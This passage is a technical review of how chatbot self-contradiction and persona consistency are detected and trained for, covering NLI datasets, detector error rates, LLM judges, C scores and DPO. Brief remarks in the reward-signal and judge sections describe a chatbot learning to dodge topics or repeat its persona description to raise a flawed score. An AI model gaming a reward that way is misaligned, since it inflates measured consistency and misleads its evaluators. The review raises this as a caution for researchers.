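Training on Dialogue NLI worked no better than training on general NLI data for the basic task. Its two-point lead on the bot conversations is a difference of 16 conversations out of 764, which could easily be chance. This is disappointing for a dataset built from dialogue, especially since a classifier trained on SNLI had done so badly on Dialogue NLI's own test.

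The last column is more favourable to the Dialogue NLI detector. When it identified an earlier turn as the source of a conflict, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the detector trained on general data. But it found only 61% of the relevant turns, while the general detector found 85%. So training on Dialogue NLI makes a detector more selective about which statements it flags as conflicting, but the detector also misses more of the conflicts that people write.

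Dialogue NLI also helped when combined with other datasets. Nie and colleagues trained detectors on five datasets together, then repeated the training without Dialogue NLI. Including it raised accuracy on the bot conversations from 81.7% to 83.6% for the pairwise detector and from 73.2% to 77.1% for the whole-conversation detector. It made no real difference on DECODE's own test set. The bot conversations were mostly between strangers getting to know each other, which may explain why examples about jobs and pets helped. Still, the pairwise detector did slightly better when trained on DECODE alone (84.7%) than on all five datasets.

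### Five false alarms for every contradiction

Half of the conversations in the balanced test end in a contradiction, but contradictions are much rarer in ordinary chat. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran the detectors on every bot utterance in the original conversations. Of those 8,933 utterances, 381 (4.3%) were contradictions.

The Dialogue NLI detector had a recall of 65.1%, meaning that it flagged that share of the contradictions. Its precision, the share of flagged utterances that really were contradictions, was only 16.3%. The approximate counts follow from these two figures:

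| | Contradictions | Other utterances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 248 | 1,270 |
| Not flagged | 133 | 7,280 |

The detector raised about five false alarms for every contradiction it found. (A few of these may be real contradictions that the workers overlooked.)

This is the same detector that scored 75% on the balanced test, and it performs about equally well in both settings. It flags 65% of contradictions and 15% of harmless utterances. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be the average of 65% and 85%, which is 75%. The precision is so low because there are 22 harmless utterances for every contradiction. If $r$ is the recall, $a$ the share of harmless utterances flagged and $\pi$ the share of utterances that are contradictions, then

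$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

With $r = 0.65$, $a = 0.15$ and $\pi = 0.043$, this gives about 16%.

The formula also implies that the detector becomes less useful as chatbots improve. If a bot contradicts itself once in 200 replies, the same error rates would produce about 46 false alarms for each contradiction found.

Training on DECODE helps, but most of the detector's alarms are still false. Its recall was 74.3% and its precision 23.9%, so it found about 283 contradictions and raised 900 false alarms. The rate of contradictions in these chats was not unusually low. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots for *CDConv* and found roughly one contradiction in every 30 turns.

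How much these errors matter depends on how the detector is used. A filter that re-ranks candidate replies, as Welleck and colleagues' did, can tolerate many false alarms, because another harmless reply often replaces the one it demotes. A system that blocks flagged replies would lose five good replies for each contradiction it stopped, and would still miss a third of the contradictions. Strict blocking, which Nie and colleagues suggest as a possible use for their own detector, makes sense only where a contradiction does far more damage than a lost reply.

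The flags are still useful as a reward signal. About 16% of flagged utterances were contradictions, compared with 1.8% of the rest, so penalising flagged replies would, on average, discourage contradictions. But about five out of six penalties would go to replies without contradictions. If the detector tends to flag harmless replies on certain subjects, the chatbot will learn to avoid those subjects, and this will improve its contradiction score.

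One remedy is to count only the contradictions that the classifier labels with high confidence. *Eval4Sim* (2026), which evaluates language models playing characters, uses an NLI classifier trained on conversational data and counts a contradiction between a persona sentence and an utterance only when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.7. It also compares the resulting rate with the rate in human conversations from Persona-Chat. The classifier will raise false alarms there too, so the comparison removes part of the error if the classifier misjudges people and models equally often.

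### The detector's score and people's judgement

Nie and colleagues used their best detector, the pairwise one trained on DECODE, as an automatic measure of consistency. They compared its average score for each of their bots with how often people had found that bot contradicting itself. The correlation was 0.81, which is good enough for a rough ranking of chatbots.

The detector was much less trustworthy once it had also chosen the replies. Nie and colleagues used it to re-rank replies from a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. They took the conversation histories from the earlier chats, half of which had led to a contradiction, so the rates are higher than in normal use. They then measured contradictions with the detector and with three human judges:

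| How BlenderBot produced its replies | Flagged by the detector | Contradictions according to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Random sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Without re-ranking, the detector and people found nearly the same number of contradictions. With random sampling and re-ranking, the detector found almost none, while people still found them in a quarter of the replies. The detector's count fell by 96% and the human count by about 19%.

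Re-ranking a varied set of replies selects the one that the detector rates least likely to be a contradiction. That reply may be consistent, or it may contain a contradiction that the detector can't recognise. Nearly all the contradictions left after re-ranking were ones the detector couldn't recognise, because it had removed the others.

Beam search tends to produce ten versions of the same reply, so the detector often had no unflagged reply to choose, and the number of replies it flagged fell much less than with random sampling. Yet people saw almost the same improvement with both methods, a little over six percentage points. The additional gain that the detector measured with random sampling apparently made no difference to them.

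This experiment used a better detector than one trained on Dialogue NLI, so a low contradiction rate measured with a Dialogue NLI detector is at least as suspect. People still found fewer contradictions after re-ranking, and the relative reduction is close to the 17% in the raw marks from Welleck and colleagues' human study.

### Contradictions that chatbots produce themselves

People wrote the contradictions in DECODE, but Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected ones that chatbots produced, in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. They gave eight chatbots conversations that ended in a follow-up question, since such questions often draw out contradictions. In one example, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet and the other person asks how often they practise. One chatbot, replying for the injured speaker, said "I don't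 do ballet myself" and claimed to have been watching a performance.

Three workers judged each reply. The collection has 10,503 replies that at least two of them called contradictory, and 17,271 that all three called consistent.

Some of the chatbots' replies contradicted themselves, as when a model said it had been to a place before and then that the place was in a country it had never visited. Sato and colleagues found this in 48 of 400 contradictory replies from the chatbots and in none of 200 human-written ones from DECODE. The chatbots' contradictions were also more ambiguous. When one worker saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78% of the time for DECODE dialogues and 30% of the time for the chatbots' replies.

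For example, a speaker says they had a promising interview, and a chatbot, writing that speaker's next line, says the company called back "to set up an interview". This is a contradiction unless it means a second interview.

Sato and colleagues then trained RoBERTa detectors on equal amounts of data from different sources, about 16,000 examples each, and tested them on equal numbers of contradictory and consistent replies. The last column of this table is the average over the eight chatbots:

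| Training data | DECODE | Nie and colleagues' bot conversations | Replies from the eight chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue NLI | 77.1% | 73.6% | 57.2% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 77.7% | 72.9% | 63.0% |
| DECODE | 95.2% | 74.9% | 59.4% |
| Chatbots' own contradictions | 84.2% | 78.7% | 74.9% |

The detector trained on Dialogue NLI scored only seven points above chance on the chatbots' replies, worse than the one trained on photo captions and other general text. The best training data were contradictions from other chatbots. Sato and colleagues always left the tested chatbot's replies out of the training set, so the detector hadn't just learned that chatbot's habits.

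The last column exaggerates how badly the older detectors would do in practice. To find contradictions efficiently, Sato and colleagues had each chatbot generate 100 candidate replies and kept the one that Nie and colleagues' detector rated most likely to be a contradiction. The consistent replies in the collection are therefore ones that a good detector had wrongly ranked as the most likely contradictions. This affects detectors trained on DECODE the most, but it makes the set difficult for any detector with similar weaknesses.

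The four detectors score within six points of each other on Nie and colleagues' bot conversations, which involve no such selection. A detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as much data, reached 82.9% and beat the one trained on chatbots' contradictions. Who wrote the training examples therefore matters less than the last column suggests, and Dialogue NLI's poor results on the collected replies probably make it look weaker than it is.

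The problem was also changing quickly. ChatGPT produced only 113 of the contradictions in the collection, while the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 produced 1,956 in reply to the same questions. Sato and colleagues examined 50 of ChatGPT's contradictory replies and found none that contradicted itself.

### What the rest of the conversation adds

A pairwise detector lacks the other speaker's turns, so it can miss a real contradiction or flag a false one. Zheng and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a user asks a bot which animals it likes, and the bot answers "Dogs, cats". When asked which animals it dislikes, the bot says cats. The two answers conflict, but "Dogs, cats" expresses no opinion without the question. In the second, a bot says that it loves rice and then, when asked whether it doesn't like noodles, says "I dislike!" Without the question, the two statements look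 contradictory, although the bot is talking about different foods.

Their dataset, CDConv, has 11,660 short Chinese conversations in which a user speaks twice and a bot replies twice. Programs wrote most of the user's second messages to provoke mistakes, for instance by rephrasing the first question or asking about something already said. Human annotators then labelled 4,351 of the bots' second replies as contradictions, of three types:

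- 70% conflicted with the conversation so far.
- 18% confused the two speakers, so that the bot replied as if it were the user.
- 12% conflicted with themselves.

Dialogue NLI has no examples designed for the last two types. It covers the topics in the largest group fairly well, because nearly all of those conflicts were about the bot's personal attributes, opinions or experiences. But Zheng and colleagues mostly started from questions addressed to "you", which invite personal answers.

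Detectors trained on the whole conversation were between one and three percentage points more accurate than detectors trained on the bot's two replies alone, depending on the language model. For a Chinese version of RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.6%. A system that looked for the three types of contradiction separately, with a different amount of context for each, reached 80.4%.

The CDConv result seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that the pairwise detector worked better on bots. However, their whole-conversation detector also did better when the test data resembled its training data, as in CDConv. It failed on other kinds of conversation. More context gives a small detector more information but also more accidental patterns to learn.

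Large language models appear to use context much better. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, tested five of them on 500 conversations from Sato and colleagues' collection, half of them with contradictions. Their system splits each reply into separate claims and asks a language model to check every claim against those from earlier turns. They ran it with and without the conversation itself, and compared it with simply asking the model to judge the reply in context. The scores are F1, out of 100:

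| Model | Claims only | Claims and conversation | Simple judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions without the conversation and 86% with it. Some claims that look contradictory could both be true. For example, a speaker with two brothers could have one who lives out of town and one who lives in the city. GPT-5 probably didn't label such pairs as contradictions until the conversation showed that both claims were about the same person. The rules behind Dialogue NLI settle these cases by assumption, but a language model that can read the conversation has less need to assume.

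(Llama's 67.0 is less impressive than it looks. Calling every reply a contradiction would score 66.7, and Llama did nearly that.)

With the simple judgement, GPT-5 labelled 89.4% of the replies correctly, without any training on contradiction labels. On replies from the same collection, Sato and colleagues' best detector averaged 75% and their Dialogue NLI detector 57%. The samples weren't identical, but the gap is large. Abdulhai and colleagues chose a language model as the judge for their rewards because they expected pre-trained classifiers to miss subtle contradictions.

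GPT-5 still wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent replies, or 8%. At that rate, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms in conversations where only 4.3% of utterances are contradictions. The real share should be lower, because Sato and colleagues' consistent replies were unusually easy to mistake for contradictions. Models newer than GPT-5 may also make fewer mistakes.

Language models share some of the smaller detectors' weaknesses. *FLUKE* (2025) made small edits to DECODE dialogues and measured how often they disrupted a model's answers. For GPT-5, spelling mistakes did so 1% of the time and edits involving negation 25%. For BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, the figure for negation was 29%. The paper attributes such errors partly to models checking whether the words of the last turn match the earlier ones, instead of whether the statements are compatible. Dialogue NLI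 contains few direct denials, so it offers little help with this problem.

A model that accurately detects labelled contradictions may still disagree with people about how consistent a conversation is. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared consistency ratings from OpenAI's o4-mini with those of five doctoral students, who rated whole conversations from 1 to 10. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55.

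### When the user changes course

Dialogue NLI and DECODE both assume that a character stays the same. People using a language model for a task often change their minds, and a detector shouldn't treat every change as a mistake. *SKG-Eval* (2026) handles this by keeping a record of what has been said and looking for phrases such as "change that to". When a user deliberately revises something, the system adjusts which earlier statements it compares with later ones.

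A user can also ask for incompatible things without noticing. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help planning a trip with a partner and children, then requests a dinner with wine pairing and a late-night jazz show. The second request doesn't mention the children, and a helpful assistant might ask whether they are still coming.

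Wang and colleagues collected 300 conversations, and people labelled the user's last message in each as an ordinary continuation, an open revision or an unacknowledged conflict. Language models then chose between the same three labels. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 43% of the 127 unacknowledged conflicts and GPT-5.5 only 11%. The models usually labelled the conflicts they missed as ordinary continuations. Wang and colleagues also had 16 models simply answer the user on a subset of 60 conflicts, and the models noticed 20% of them on average.

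The same models can do well at finding a chatbot's contradictions but badly here, because the conflict is between unstated requirements. No single sentence says that the evening must suit children, so both a list of personal facts and a comparison of two sentences would miss the conflict.

A small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,487 artificial examples, recognised 84% of the conflicts. Like Dialogue NLI's examples, these start from a structured record. A language model lists the user's stated and implied requirements, invents a new one that conflicts with one of them, and writes a message that implies the new requirement, so the message is labelled as a conflict.

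Wang and colleagues, by contrast, checked the labels before training. They used a language model to verify that the two requirements conflicted, that the message expressed the new one, and that the label still held in the context of the whole conversation. Two people who reviewed 100 of the finished examples agreed with 93% and 95% of the labels. When Wang and colleagues replaced these checks with a single check of the finished message, the trained model detected only 24% of the conflicts.

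## The labels in the training of large language models

A classifier trained on Dialogue NLI should be most reliable on Persona-Chat conversations, because its training sentences come from them. Lee and colleagues applied one to these conversations in MoCoRP, a method for teaching a chatbot how each persona sentence relates to the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot either learns to predict the classifier's numerical output for every persona sentence during training or receives the output as labels in its prompt. The method makes little use of the labelled pairs themselves.

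### A memory for entailment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues*, gave a chatbot a separate memory for what it learned from Dialogue NLI. The chatbot, LMEDR, is built on BART, a language model from Facebook with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

The memory consists of ten vectors (lists of numbers), $M_1, \dots, M_{10}$. In the first stage of training, the encoder reads the premise of an entailing pair and gives each vector a weight $\pi_i$. The decoder then receives the mixture

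$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \pi_i M_i$$

and has to write the hypothesis. In the second stage the vectors stay fixed while the chatbot trains on conversations, with the persona in place of the premise. The two stages alternate. A second memory, for how the turns of a conversation fit together, trains only in the second stage.

Chen and colleagues used only entailing pairs, so the 110,110 contradictions in the training set had no effect on the memory. LMEDR could learn that a chess player might mention chess tournaments, but it had no examples of what a chess player wouldn't say.

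LMEDR's entailment memory raised the C score (entailed persona sentences minus contradicted ones) from 22.1 to 25.3. Four people also rated 100 replies for consistency on a scale from 1 to 3. LMEDR averaged 2.31, compared with 2.20 for the best earlier system they rated. They didn't rate LMEDR without the memory.

### Predicting the classifier's scores

Lee and colleagues also built on BART. Their RoBERTa classifier matched 92.4% of the Dialogue NLI test labels. It compares each human reply in the ConvAI2 training data with each of the speaker's persona sentences and produces probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. BART learns to predict these probabilities from the persona and the conversation so far, without the reply.

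If $P_k$ is the classifier's probability for label $k$ and $Q_k$ is BART's, the loss for one persona sentence is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}} = \sum_{k} P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and BART's, which is zero when they agree. Suppose the bus driver asks about the weekend, and the nurse's real reply mentions walking the dogs. For "i have two dogs", the classifier might give 0.90 to entailment, 0.09 to neutral and 0.01 to contradiction. If BART predicts 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02, the loss is about 1.15. Training adds a tenth of this loss to the ordinary losses for imitating the real reply and for telling it apart from random replies.

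BART's predictions also affect what it writes. Another layer turns the three scores for each persona sentence into a vector, and the average of these vectors goes into the decoder before the first word.

In practice, BART mostly learns to predict which persona sentence is about to come up. The classifier labelled 84% of ConvAI2 pairs as neutral, 14% as entailments and only 1.8% as contradictions, since people seldom contradicted their personas. The training therefore contains very little information about contradictions.

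Lee and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by starting each round of training with about 13,000 pairs from Dialogue NLI. This made almost no difference on ConvAI2, where the C score was 15.96 with the extra pairs and 16.00 without them. Using two to six times as many pairs didn't help either.

The design may explain this. According to the paper's equations, BART's encoder reads only the premise when it predicts the label of a Dialogue NLI pair. A premise such as "i have two dogs" can appear with all three labels, so BART can do little better than guess. In a conversation, the other speaker's question gives some clue to the answer.

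### What the C score measures

Madotto and colleagues proposed the C score in 2019. For a reply $u$ and persona sentences $p_1, \dots, p_m$, it is

$$C(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s(u, p_i)$$

where $s$ is 1 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neutral.

Entailments and contradictions cancel out, as in Song and colleagues' reward, so the nurse's reply about loving both country music and flying should score 0. A reply that repeats all five of the nurse's persona sentences would score 5, whatever the question was.

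On ConvAI2, ordinary BART had a C score of 15.04, and the seven reported versions of MoCoRP scored between 15.86 and 16.06. The gain is probably more than luck, although there is only one ordinary BART to compare them with. As with BoB, the score doesn't show whether MoCoRP contradicted its personas less or mentioned them more. The test is also circular, like the tests of the re-ranking filter, because the classifier that supplied BART's training targets also computed the C scores.

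A higher C score may not be an improvement. Lee and colleagues don't state the unit of their figures. Applying the formula to the classifier's labels for the human replies gives 55 per 100 replies, or 12.2 per 100 pairs of a reply and a persona sentence. The second unit fits better with GPT-4o's ratings of how well 100 replies from each source used the persona. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.47 for BART, 0.49 for MoCoRP and 0.46 for people. If BART's 15.04 were per 100 replies, BART would express its persona far less than people do, which is inconsistent with the similar ratings. If the figures are per 100 pairs, ordinary BART already expressed its persona more than people did, and MoCoRP expressed it more still.

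C scores from different papers are hard to compare, and even the ranking of the models can change. LMEDR beat ordinary BART by 25.3 to 21.3 in Chen and colleagues' tests, but lost by 13.5 to 15.0 in Lee and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues' BART was better than Chen and colleagues' at picking the real reply from 20 candidates (90.5% compared with 86.9%), so the reversal may be due to a better-trained BART as well as a different classifier.

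### Drafting a reply and labelling it

For large language models, Lee and colleagues put the labels in the prompt instead of changing the model's architecture:

1. A first model drafts a reply from the persona and the conversation.
2. The classifier compares the draft with each persona sentence and chooses a label.
3. A second model, trained from the same base model, receives the conversation and the persona with a label after each sentence. It writes the final reply without seeing the draft.

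In the paper's example, the speaker is a stunt double who reads twenty books a year, eats only kosher food and grew up in a single-parent household. The sentence about being a stunt double has the label "Entailment" and the other three have "Neutral". The labels work as a hint about which fact to mention.

The prompt describes the labels as relations to the expected final reply, but they actually describe the draft. A contradiction label is more confusing because it wrongly implies that the final reply should contradict the persona sentence, as the draft did. The second model might still learn to correct such mistakes, because people wrote its training replies and rarely contradicted their personas.

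### Direct preference optimisation

Lee and colleagues trained both models to imitate human replies and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. It compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before this stage, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

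Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on how the probability of one reply changes relative to the other, so it can fall even when both replies become less probable.

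Unlikelihood training also penalizes the harmless words in a contradiction, and DPO partly avoids this. If the preferred reply is "i have two dogs" and the rejected one is "i have no dogs", the terms for "i have" are the same in both halves of the bracket, so they cancel. Training then affects only the words from "two" and "no" onwards. Many contradictions in Dialogue NLI repeat most of the sentence they contradict, so they could make good rejected replies.

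Lee and colleagues used random distractors, replies taken from elsewhere in the dataset. A distractor is usually off topic and written for a different character. Training the model to prefer the real reply teaches it to be relevant and to use its own persona, but a distractor contradicts that persona only by chance.

These are the C scores on ConvAI2, with and without the classifier's labels in the prompt:

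| Model | Imitation, no labels | Imitation, labels | DPO, no labels | DPO, labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 18.83 | 18.95 | 21.20 | 20.70 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 17.36 | 17.47 | 18.57 | 18.62 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 16.46 | 16.57 | 17.35 | 17.78 |

The labels made almost no difference on average, changing the score by 0.05 across the six comparisons. Llama 3 with DPO gained the most, while Qwen2 with DPO lost 0.5. DPO without the labels raised the score by an average of 1.5, probably because a human reply expresses the speaker's persona much more often than a random reply does.

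Qwen2 had the highest C scores of the three models, although it was by far the smallest and its replies had less word overlap with human replies than Mistral's did. This is another reason to doubt that a higher C score means a better chatbot.

### Rejecting replies written without the persona

A more relevant rejected reply fits the conversation but ignores the persona. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, produced such replies without contradiction labels. They trained a model to choose the relevant persona sentence and to reply in character. Then they had it write replies to 6,500 Persona-Chat conversations without seeing the personas. For DPO, they used these as the rejected replies and the human ones as the preferred replies.

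They report the C score as an average per reply:

| Training | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the final stage | 0.521 | 0.641 |
| Final stage with imitation only | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| Final stage with DPO | 0.811 | 0.909 |

In the second row, which serves as a control, more training on human replies didn't raise the C score, so the improvement came from comparing them with the rejected replies. The size of the gain is less certain, because Li, Liu and colleagues used the C score on a validation set to decide when to stop training. Their classifier was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, then further trained on Persona-Chat, so the figures aren't comparable with those for MoCoRP.

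Human ratings changed less. Two annotators rated 100 replies for persona consistency from 1 to 3. The Llama chatbot averaged 2.82, and a version trained by a simpler method, with a C score of 0.642, averaged 2.69. The ratings and the C score sometimes disagreed. Two other GPT-2 chatbots had nearly equal C scores, 0.173 and 0.170, but the annotators rated their consistency at 1.14 and 2.15.

This training can also encourage a chatbot to bring up its persona unnecessarily, because most of the rejected replies are presumably neutral rather than contradictory. In one example, the persona included "I have a dog named pedro", and the other speaker, a vet, had mentioned having a dog and living in Florida. The Llama chatbot replied that it loved Florida and had a dog named pedro, and then asked whether the vet had a pet. Both annotators gave this reply full marks, including for coherence, although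 the vet had already answered the question.

Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025), in *Score Before You Speak*, created lower-quality replies by changing one noun at a time in human-written ones. They used another model to score how similar each changed reply was to the original, rather than labeling the changed replies as contradictions, because many turned out to be paraphrases. They trained the chatbot on all the replies, with each reply's score in the prompt, and always set the score to 1.0 when using the chatbot. Four people rated its persona consistency at 2.86 out of 3, compared with 2.58 for a chatbot trained the ordinary way.

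A similarity score is an imperfect substitute for a contradiction label. Changing "dogs" to "cats" in "i have two dogs" produces a very similar sentence that conflicts with the persona. Three quarters of the changed replies scored between 0.7 and 1.0, which makes it hard to separate harmless changes from harmful ones by score.

### A language model as the judge

The language-model judge that Abdulhai and colleagues used for their rewards, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, replaced both the labels and the classifier. They defined three measures with it, in which $J$ is 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if it doesn't. If $D$ is the character description and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the lines the character speaks, the first two are

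$$\text{prompt-to-line} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(D, r_t), \qquad \text{line-to-line} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Prompt-to-line consistency covers persona contradictions and line-to-line consistency covers self-contradictions. For the third measure, the judge writes $K = 5$ multiple-choice questions about the description, with correct answers $a_k$. The character answers them after every line, and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is its answer to question $k$ after line $t$:

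$$\text{Q\&A} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Suppose the nurse speaks four lines: "i just got off a night shift", "my sister lives next door", "i'm an only child" and "i love flying". Only the last conflicts with the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4. The third line conflicts with the second, so line-to-line consistency is 2/3. If the nurse gets the question about flying wrong after the last line and answers everything else correctly, Q&A consistency is 19/20. (The Q&A test is fairly easy, because the character's prompt still contains the description when it answers.)

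The measures can differ sharply. In casual conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without further training scored 0.992 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.619 for prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, but 38% of its lines conflicted with its description. A model that has settled into the wrong character can still be consistent with its own earlier lines.

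#### Training with the judge's score

Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The model wrote its side of a conversation line by line, with the whole conversation so far as input, and each line received its own reward. Before this reinforcement learning (PPO), the model learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue written by three language models. They also tried KTO, which learns from a fixed set of replies marked good or bad. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

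| Role | Before training | Imitation | KTO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The 58.5% improvement for the conversation partner came almost entirely from imitation. The other two models that wrote the training conversations had scored 0.871 and 0.955 in this role, so their lines were better examples than the Llama model's own. The judge's reward clearly helped in the student and patient roles, where imitation didn't.

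KTO is the closest of these methods to Shea and Yu's, since both learn from fixed replies marked good or bad. KTO made the student and the patient less consistent than they were before any training. However, the marks came from the judge and the replies from language models, so this isn't a test of the Dialogue NLI labels.

Larger models had little room for improvement in casual conversation, which is where the jobs, pets and tastes in Dialogue NLI belong. Without special training, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.974 for consistency and Qwen3 with 32 billion scored 0.989. Llama's score may be too high, because the same model was the judge. When playing therapy patients, the two models scored only 0.639 and 0.459.

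#### Checking the judge

Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to rate the consistency of individual lines from 1 to 6 and treated ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with people on 90% of lines for the student, 88% for the patient and 75% in casual conversation. People agreed with each other no more than 75% of the time in any of the three roles. The judge did worst on Q&A consistency in casual conversation, where it agreed with people 50% of the time.

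Simple agreement can be high because most lines are consistent, so the paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. It gives two sets of averages. In the text, kappa is 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 among people. In the tables, it is 0.552 and 0.303. Both sets show higher agreement between the judge and people than among people, but the human ratings are a rather unreliable standard.

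Some of the judge's printed decisions are doubtful. One patient is described as having imposter syndrome and attributing every success to luck. The patient told the therapist they felt "on borrowed time", as if one wrong move would bring everything down. The judge labelled this inconsistent because the description mentions luck but not a fear of failure. However, a fear of being found out is typical of imposter syndrome, and a reward based on such decisions would push the model towards repeating the description.

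The judge can also miss contradictions, because for this measure it is given each line without the rest of the conversation. A character who works at a brewery in Wisconsin claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work for a search-and-rescue charity. The judge flagged this but not a later line about having spent over five years with the same charity, which looks harmless by itself.

### What researchers use in 2026

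Recent studies of persona consistency mostly use language models as judges. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to score role-playing agents. Its scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) uses the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and converts the model's scores to the human scale using 50 human-rated samples in each language. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge reads a personality profile, the conversation and a reply, and returns a whole number from 1 to 5.

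In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) tested two language models as judges of ConvAI2 replies. The models agreed closely with two human annotators, while measures of word overlap did not. If "Yes" is changed to "No" in "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", the reply still scores 89 out of 100 on a common overlap measure. However, the sample was only 20 dialogues, and Traum was one of the annotators.

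Training data have changed too. Xu and colleagues trained their model on 8,932 characters from books and on 3,500 pairs of profiles and dialogues. Each book character's record had to cover at least four of five areas, such as personality, knowledge and style. Most of this information cannot be expressed in a Dialogue NLI triple.

Shin and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they measured consistency. They computed the C score for Persona-Chat but not for a second dataset with longer personas, because the score would have needed a classifier trained for that dataset. They also proposed a measure that compares the persona topics in the other speaker's message with those in the reply, which requires no contradiction labels. A chatbot loses points for bringing up its persona when the message is unrelated to it, and for ignoring a part of its persona that is relevant to the message.

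*Eval4Sim* still relies on Dialogue NLI. It avoids model judges because their scores depend on the wording of the prompt and are hard to explain. Instead, it uses a classifier that matches 95.4% of Dialogue NLI labels to check for persona contradictions and self-contradictions. Its "naturalness" score combines these two checks (weighted 0.126 and 0.309) with a comparison of each turn to the one before it (0.565), which treats a contradiction as poor conversation. But those two turns usually come from different speakers. If one says "i'm a nurse" and the other says "i drive a school bus", the statements would count as a contradiction under the rules behind Dialogue NLI, although both can be true.

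None of these 2026 studies trains a chatbot on the Dialogue NLI labels, and none compares a Dialogue NLI classifier and a language-model judge against human ratings of the same replies.
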